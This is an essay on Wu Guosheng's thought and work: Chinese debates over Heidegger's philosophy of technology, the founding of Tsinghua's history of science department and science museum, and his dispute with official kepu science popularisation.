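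One target of the new criticism was the old project of reforming the Chinese "national character". Tao asks whether the project was a way to renew the nation or a mistake that led the Chinese to see themselves as the West's "other". Wu shares the later critics' doubts about modernisation, but he still explains what China lacked by comparing it with Greece and Christian Europe, as writers of the 1980s often did. His doubts come from within European philosophy, and he could hold them without thinking better of Chinese tradition.

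Wu objects to reducing science and technology to their usefulness, and he thinks most Chinese people received them in this reduced form. He does not object to science itself. At an event in November 2025 for the thirtieth anniversary of *The Journey of Science*, he said that whoever grasps the spirit of science grasps the soul of modern society.

Li Sanhu, a philosopher of technology at the Communist Party school in Guangzhou, raises a problem for this kind of criticism in *当代技术哲学具体化转向与技术政治哲学解释学* (2023). He argues that Western philosophers of technology, who come from the countries that modernised first, ask whether modern technology is good, while for people in a country that modernised late, the central experience has been having or lacking it. Li wants Chinese philosophers to start from that experience and to study how states struggle with one another over control of technology.

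Li is surely right that the question of having technology came first for most Chinese people in the twentieth century. A reader who remembers famine or foreign invasion may find Heidegger's worry about the Rhine a luxury. But the two questions are compatible. A government that sets out to acquire an industry also has to decide what kind of society to build around it, and that is harder to change later. Li's argument works better as a complaint about what Heideggerians leave out than as a reason to stop asking their questions.

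Hui takes Heidegger's diagnosis seriously but denies that technology is one thing with a single history from the Greeks to the power station. He thinks each culture's techniques belong to its own understanding of the cosmos and the moral order, and that Chinese techniques have a history that Heidegger's account cannot provide. This is also a problem for Wu, because an account that begins with *technê* explains little about how a Chinese craftsman understood his work.

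### The charge that the criticism is too general

Feenberg made the most damaging objection to Heidegger in *Questioning Technology* (1999). He argued that Heidegger's account of technology was too abstract to distinguish electricity from atom bombs. There is some support for this in a 1949 lecture, where Heidegger said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. A theory that treats the two as essentially the same misses what matters most about at least one of them.

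In *海德格尔是技术本质论者吗？* ("Is Heidegger an Essentialist about Technology?", 2019), Zhu Haibin of Northwest Normal University in Lanzhou defends Heidegger against part of the charge. He concedes that most leading philosophers of technology consider Heidegger an essentialist, but argues that they have the wrong idea of essence in mind. In his view, they mean a fixed set of features that all technologies share, whereas Heidegger meant something that keeps coming about in history and could come about differently. Zhu would call Heidegger a "meta-essentialist" at most, because he asked where the ordinary concept of essence comes from.

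This seems a fair reading of Heidegger, who does use the word that way, but it does not help anyone choose between a dam and a wind farm. Zhu answers the criticism about essences but not the separate criticism about guidance. Wu's colleagues still discuss the subject. In 2025 Li Hongyu and Hu Yilin published a paper on Heidegger, freedom and the debate over "Technology" in the singular and "technologies" in the plural.

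Don Ihde, an American philosopher who had also started from phenomenology, thought Heidegger was out of date. In *21 世纪的技术科学* (2014) ("Technoscience in the Twenty-First Century"), he agrees that Heidegger described the huge industrial technologies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries accurately, but says that newer ones, such as nanotechnology, medical imaging and mobile phones, are small and electronic, and that philosophers have to study them in practice, case by case. His examples are less of a problem for Heidegger than he suggests, because size was never the main point of the power station. A phone that records where its owner goes, so that a company can sell the information, turns a person into stock more thoroughly than any turbine did. Medical imaging is a better case for Ihde, because a scan can show a doctor something that was already there but that nobody could see.

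The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey focuses more on what the field should do next. His *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn* (2010) argues that the subject had entered a new era over the previous twenty-five years, mostly for the better, though large gaps remained. In a later article, *技术哲学* (2014), he called the twentieth-century work "reflective" because it tried to understand technology and its effects on society. He wants a "constructive" philosophy that also guides those who develop, regulate and use technology.

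Wu's preface comes close to answering this. One of the approaches that Liu Zheng criticises is the kind of constructive work Brey has in mind. Peter-Paul Verbeek, another Dutch philosopher, argues that designers should build moral considerations into objects because objects already influence how people behave. A speed bump, for example, makes drivers slow down whether or not they care about the children in the street. According to Wu, Liu argues that designers will fail to guide people's behaviour through objects if they do not understand the norms already present in bodily perception.

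In its strong form, that claim about practice is probably wrong, because speed bumps work even though the engineers who install them have seldom read Merleau-Ponty. A weaker form is more plausible, since drivers brake for the bump and speed up after it. The bump changes what they do at one spot without making them more careful of the children.

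## Building a department and arguing about science communication

In October 1999, having just returned to Peking University, Wu proposed at a symposium that historians of science should take up science communication, and that Shanghai Jiao Tong University's new history of science department should teach it as a specialism. Eighteen years later he was running his own department at Tsinghua, with a museum attached. For much of that time he also argued with supporters of *kepu* (科普), the official Chinese system of science popularisation, over what the public needs to know about science.

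### The case for the discipline

Wu published the article "The Significance of the History of Science" in the *Chinese Journal for the History of Science and Technology* in 2005, according to IsisCB. In his 2012 essay on Kuhn, he explains what he thinks historians can offer that scientists cannot.

In that essay Wu separates "scientists' history of science" from the history that professional historians write. The first kind includes only past work that agrees with current science, arranged by date, so science looks like a steady accumulation of facts. Kuhn traced this picture to textbooks, which scientists rewrite after each scientific revolution so that earlier researchers seem to have worked on today's problems by today's rules. Popular books then simplify the textbooks, and philosophers of science formalise them.

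Wu accepts that scientists may misunderstand their own work, and says people in China might call this claim "anti-science". If he is right, a physics degree does not teach students what kind of activity physics is, and popular books based on textbooks spread the same misunderstanding to other readers. In his anniversary speech on *The Journey of Science* in November 2025, Wu said he had wanted Chinese readers to know that science did not fall from the sky and has its own cultural roots.

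This is a good argument for having historians of science, but it does not show that they need their own department. The practical reason for one is how China classifies the subject. Liu Bing (2026), a historian of science who has worked with Wu for many years, writes that China lists the history of science among the natural sciences, although it is by nature a branch of history. Its scholars therefore fit awkwardly into both science and history departments.

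### Tsinghua's department

Tsinghua founded the Department of the History of Science within its humanities faculty on 16 May 2017. The physicist and Nobel laureate C. N. Yang attended the ceremony on 30 June, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua founds Department of the History of Science*. The department began with four fields: Western science and technology, modern Chinese science and technology, the philosophy of science and technology, and science communication together with museum studies.

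Work on the history of science at Tsinghua predates the department. The *About Us* page of Tsinghua University's Department of the History of Science mentions pioneering work there in the 1940s and 1950s, including Liu Xianzhou's on mechanical engineering and Liang Sicheng's on architecture. Tsinghua had been able to award master's degrees in the history of science since 2003. The new department added an undergraduate minor in 2018, doctoral degrees in 2019 and a postdoctoral station in 2023.

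In February 2022 the Chinese authorities approved the history of science as an undergraduate major. Until then, Tsinghua students could minor in it but could specialise only in graduate school. The department says that Tsinghua "played a major role" in the approval but names no one. Wu was the department's founding chair and in 2020 sat on the State Council's appraisal group for the discipline, so he may well have contributed. However, that group deals with graduate degrees, and no dated record describes what he did for the major.

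The major has attracted few students so far. Tsinghua University's yearbook for 2025 lists one undergraduate from the 2023 intake, one from 2024 and six from 2025. Most of the department's own students are postgraduates, 34 of them master's students and 23 doctoral. It also teaches many undergraduates from elsewhere in the university, and that year it offered them 17 courses, from Latin to the history of global health. The yearbook names Wu as chair in February. Its staff news includes an appointment, a retirement and a promotion, but no later change of chair.

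Staff and students meet every Wednesday morning to hear one or two people present work in progress. In 2025 they held 28 of these meetings and published 48 papers. One paper, by Lu Bolin, reviews the debate over whether medieval ideas about God's unlimited will led to modern science. The claim that they did is a central step in Wu's account of the origins of modern science.

The department also has a book series, a textbook series and a collection of papers, *清华科史哲* (Tsinghua History and Philosophy of Science). Wu edited the collection's second volume in 2025. The third includes his essay "Towards a General History of Science" and his translation of Aristarchus, the Greek astronomer who used geometry to estimate the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon.

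Wu's speciality, the history of scientific ideas, is now only part of what the department does. In a talk there in March 2025, the postdoctoral researcher Yan Bichen described a division in the field between scholars who study ideas and those who study objects and practices. He thought students should learn both approaches before choosing one. At Tsinghua they can work on objects in the museum.

### The science museum

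Tsinghua put the department in charge of building and managing the university's science museum, according to Tsinghua University's *The department of the history of science*. Wu is the museum's director. The university first planned to open it in 2021, for its 110th anniversary. By September 2025 the planned opening had moved to 2027, according to Zou's *Tsinghua building new home for science museum* (*China Daily*, 2025). The permanent building will have about 6,000 square metres, with a main hall, a hall on Tsinghua's history and a gallery for special exhibitions. Until it opens, the museum puts on exhibitions in the humanities building.

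Wu told Zou that China had long lacked a comprehensive science museum. The Ministry of Science and Technology counted 1,890 science centres and science museums in 2024, but Chinese science centres (科技馆) mostly use purpose-built exhibits to show how things work, and many science museums cover a single field, such as geology. Wu wants a museum that collects historical instruments from all the sciences and does research on them. In 2020, for the project's second anniversary, he gave a lecture on what a science museum is (Tsinghua University Science Museum, 2021).

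Tsinghua University Science Museum's yearbook for 2023, *清华大学科学博物馆（筹）2023年鉴* (2024), records a collection of 6,420 items or sets, up from 344 at the end of 2017. Of the 364 that arrived in 2023, Tsinghua departments transferred 146 and private donors gave 123. The museum bought only 41, all but one from abroad. Its older pieces include a seventeenth-century Persian astrolabe, an instrument for finding the time and the positions of stars. In 2024 a graduate paid for a British microscope of about 1800 and a telescope of about 1790 (Tsinghua University Science Museum, 2024).

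Originals from the Scientific Revolution are very rare, so the museum also makes or commissions replicas. It ordered a copy of Galileo's telescope from the Galileo Museum in Florence and built its own models of Tycho Brahe's instruments. A replica of Su Song's water-driven astronomical clock tower, from eleventh-century China, is planned as an important exhibit in the new building. Historians still disagree about how the original worked, and Lin Tsung-yi, an engineer who joined the museum in 2023, has proposed a new design.

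The exhibition "The Radio Wave Era", which opened around the start of April 2025, is a good example of how the museum uses its objects. Tsinghua University scheduled it to run until March 2026. According to the university, it had 128 artefacts in five sections, with historical images, interactive installations and works by contemporary artists. It followed radio from theory to industry. James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, Heinrich Hertz produced them in his laboratory in the late 1880s, and within about ten years Guglielmo Marconi was selling wireless telegraphy.

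Wu edited the catalogue, which came out in June 2025. According to *The Radio Wave Era*, by Tsinghua University's Department of the History of Science, it covers 112 types of radio equipment, many of them now hard to find. Each entry describes how the device works, how it developed, what people used it for and how it came into the collection. Readers can therefore follow a technical idea through actual machines, which a history of theories would leave out. The catalogue is also meant as a tribute to radio's pioneers, an aim close in spirit to the official popularisation Wu has criticised.

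The museum works with that system too. In March 2023 it received an award from the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the body that leads *kepu*, for its part in the 2022 National Science Popularisation Day. It has also carried out a CAST project on how universities can organise *kepu*. Some of its exhibitions are closer to Wu's ideal. For an online exhibition on disability and technology, the museum and its partners, including the MIT Museum, asked disabled people to describe their experience of using and making technology, and added a message board where others could respond.

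### Three names for one activity

Wu set out his criticism of *kepu* in "Science Communication in Contemporary China", published in March 2016, shortly before he left Peking University. He distinguishes three names, each with its own group of supporters:

| Name | In use since | Main supporters | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kepu* (科普) | 1950s | CAST and its officials | What to communicate |
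| Science and technology communication (科技传播) | 1990s | Media scholars and science journalists | How to communicate it |
| Science communication (科学传播) | 2000s | Historians and philosophers of science | Why communicate it |

The middle group grew out of communication studies, which reached China in the 1980s. Tsinghua and the University of Science and Technology of China started degrees in science and technology editing in 1986 and 1987, and later renamed them. Wu thinks CAST accepted this group's vocabulary easily because the group shared CAST's aims and only wanted better methods. He belongs to the third group and argues against the first.

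He makes three charges against *kepu*. The first is that it is statist. (The paper's English abstract uses the word "nationalism", but Wu's argument is about state control.) In August 1950 a national conference of scientists set up an association to popularise science and technology, and *kepu* began as the short form of its name. There, the Communist Party veteran Wu Yuzhang said that scientific work no longer depended on private support and had become the business of the state. In 1958 the association merged with a federation of scientific societies to form CAST, whose branches reach down to counties and even townships. A 2002 law requires governments at every level to lead *kepu* and include it in their economic and social plans.

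Wu's second criticism is that *kepu* is utilitarian. The 1950 association's first aim was for working people to master scientific methods of production, and much of what followed was technical training for farmers and factory workers. Wu links this to a habit of valuing technology over science and applied science over pure science, which he traces to the late nineteenth century.

The third charge is scientism. The association's second aim was to explain nature correctly and eliminate superstition, and the 2002 law requires people working in *kepu* to oppose pseudoscience. Song Zhenghai, a historian of science, and about 150 others objected in an open letter, warning that the word "pseudoscience" could become a pretext for destroying traditional culture. Wu thinks scientism took hold in China because Western armies had shown what science could do, and because the rejection of tradition in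 the May Fourth period, around 1919, left people in need of a new belief. They then gave science the sole authority that Confucianism had once held.

The first two charges are easy to support, because the official texts state these aims openly, though officials would probably see nothing wrong with most of them. Scientism is harder to show. A doctor can campaign against fake cancer cures without believing that science settles questions of ethics or religion, and a law against pseudoscience doesn't have to imply that belief either. Wu also says that from the 1990s *kepu* covered scientific method, thought and spirit as well as knowledge, mainly because a number of scientists had come to believe in *qigong* and paranormal powers in the 1980s. He sees this expansion as more scientism. But learning how scientists test claims also makes people better able to question what scientists tell them,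 as Wu wants them to.

### What Wu's group proposed

In a May 2000 speech at an event for a Wuhan television programme on science, Wu proposed replacing *kepu* with science communication. He said *kepu* sends knowledge one way, from scientists to the public, and serves the scientific community. Science communication would go both ways and serve civic culture. It would also draw on the history and philosophy of science, whereas *kepu* had relied on literature to make science more palatable.

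In June 2001 Peking University set up a Center for Science Communication, which drew in Liu Bing and Jiang Jinsong from Tsinghua, among others. Its members became known as the critical school. *The humanist challenge to China's dominant policies for popularizing science and technology* (Fu and Nielsen, 2023) describes the school as mixing Chinese debates about scientism and humanism with Western social studies of science. According to the paper, the school aims to reconcile science with the humanities, start a real dialogue with the public and give citizens more power.

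Wu developed the idea in 2003 by examining the word "communication". The Chinese term, *chuanbo* (传播), suggests broadcasting, whereas the English word can also mean exchange. He wanted the public to take part in science policy decisions and to contribute directly to knowledge in natural history. For instance, an amateur who records when birds arrive each spring produces data that a biologist can use.

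The titles of two of his books match the two sides of this programme. *Towards the Science Communication* (科学走向传播) uses the group's chosen name, and *Lectures on the Reflections on Science* (反思科学讲演录) uses the word *fansi* (反思, "reflection"). In the Kuhn essay, Wu uses *fansi* to mean asking, as Kant did, what makes science possible and where its limits are. He insists that this kind of criticism is directed at scientism, not science.

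CAST's supporters disliked the proposal from the start. Ge Ting, who ran CAST's information centre, opposed the change of name in December 2000. Liu Huajie, Wu's colleague at Peking University, then argued that *kepu* took the government's standpoint, while science communication took the citizen's. Zhang Daoyi, honorary chairman of the Chinese association of popular science writers, asked in reply whether China's government was not the people's government. Xu Zhongren, head of the Xinhua News Agency's research institute, accused Wu of rejecting the Party's leadership of journalism.

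These replies are about political loyalty and contain little about how people learn science or what they should do with it. But Zhang had a point that a state-run campaign can serve the public's interests, for example by explaining how to avoid an infectious disease.

Wu's group has spread its vocabulary more successfully than its ideas. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a bureau of science communication in 2013, and in 2015 CAST renamed its annual list of top *kepu* events using the same term. Wu counts these changes as influence. But by his own account, CAST had already adopted one new term without changing its aims, so it may have done the same in 2015.

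### The case for kepu

In the late 1950s, when CAST began its work, about 80 per cent of Chinese people could not read or write, according to Li Daguang, a specialist in science communication. A lecture on crop disease or boiling water could do much good in a village without a school, and two-way dialogue about science policy would have seemed a strange priority. In 1994 the Party leadership and the State Council gave *kepu* a wider purpose. They called it part of the country's basic education, and wanted science to defeat "feudal superstition" and ignorance.

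Its defenders now rely mainly on surveys of scientific literacy. Science and Technology Daily (2023) reported that the share of citizens who meet the official standard rose from 3.27 per cent in 2010 to 12.93 per cent in 2022. Qian Yan, deputy director of the China Science and Technology Museum, credited government investment, above all in science centres, whose number grew from 118 in 2012 to 446. The investment probably helped, but far more young people also went to university in those years, and the survey figures alone do not show how much each contributed.

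*Kepu* is not unique to China. In *Communication and Popularization of Science and Technology in China*, Ren Fujun, a former head of CAST's research institute for *kepu*, and Zhai Jiequan point out that Europeans began a movement for the public understanding of science in the 1980s and that the United States made scientific literacy a national goal in the 1990s. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to state support itself, but it does not address Wu's complaint that in China the state also directs the work.

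Wu wrote in 2016 that *kepu* had been losing ground for twenty years. Schools had taken over basic science, companies had taken over technical training, and the mass media reached more people. The number of newspapers had grown from 78 in 1978 to more than 2,000 in 1998. His 2013 article "Popular Science Publishing in Contemporary China", in the journal *Public Understanding of Science*, discussed books. Fan Chunping, who has also studied this industry, describes a wave of publishing on science and culture between 1992 and 2005, when *The Journey of Science* first appeared.

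The decline Wu described has not continued, at least by official measures. Funding for *kepu* reached 22.2 billion yuan in 2024, 77 per cent of it from government, and about 2.2 million people worked in the field full-time or part-time. Science and technology museums had 104 million visits that year, according to CAST's *China's sci-tech museums draw over 100m visits in 2024* (2025). Wu's museum had 22,412 visits in 2023.

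### Learning science or judging it

Some defenders of science worry that criticism like Wu's does harm. *Analysis and Affirmation of the Value of Science* reviews a century of criticism of science by Chinese intellectuals, especially in the humanities. It argues that science gives people reason, strength and self-respect, and that it supports the humanities and is not their enemy. Many Chinese readers openly oppose genetically modified crops and gene editing, and a biologist who writes popular articles argued in Sixth Tone that such distrust can be a major obstacle to research.

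There is little evidence that philosophers caused the distrust, though the worry is reasonable. People can oppose genetically modified food because of food scandals or rumours without having heard of the critical school. Official backing may even add to the distrust. Chinese scientists interviewed for *The ‘credibility paradox’ in China’s science communication* (Zhang, 2015) found that the public trusted them more when no institution visibly endorsed them. If that is common, a scientist who speaks independently may do more for public trust than a state campaign.

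Some people in the official system shared at least some of Wu's concerns. Zhu Dajian (2001), a management professor writing in a CAST journal, argued that *kepu* should combine science with the humanities instead of promoting only science and technology. The central disagreement is over whether the public should mainly learn science or also judge it. CAST's surveys measure learning. Wu thinks science is by nature the knowledge of an elite, while a democratic society needs the consent of free individuals. He thinks science communication should deal with the resulting tension.

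Genetically modified rice shows why both sides have a case. Whether eating it damages the liver is a question for toxicologists, not for a public vote. But whether shops must label it, and who should pay if the modified genes spread to a neighbour's field, depend on what people value and which risks they accept. Biologists have no special authority over these choices. People who know nothing about genes will choose badly, though, so they need the knowledge that *kepu* offers. Wu's call for "equal" communication does not separate the two kinds of question clearly enough, so it could be read to mean that the public's opinion on liver damage counts as much as the toxicologists'.

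Official *kepu* has begun to ask the public for its views. Science and Technology Daily (2026) describes a centre in Shenzhen that held public hearings on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a machine. It reports that the hearings helped cut the project's development time by a fifth and avoid nine potential ethical risks. The public did some judging there, and avoiding the risks is a real benefit, but the newspaper presents the hearings mainly as a way for companies to innovate faster. For Wu, people at such a hearing would also need to be able to decide that the project should slow down or stop.
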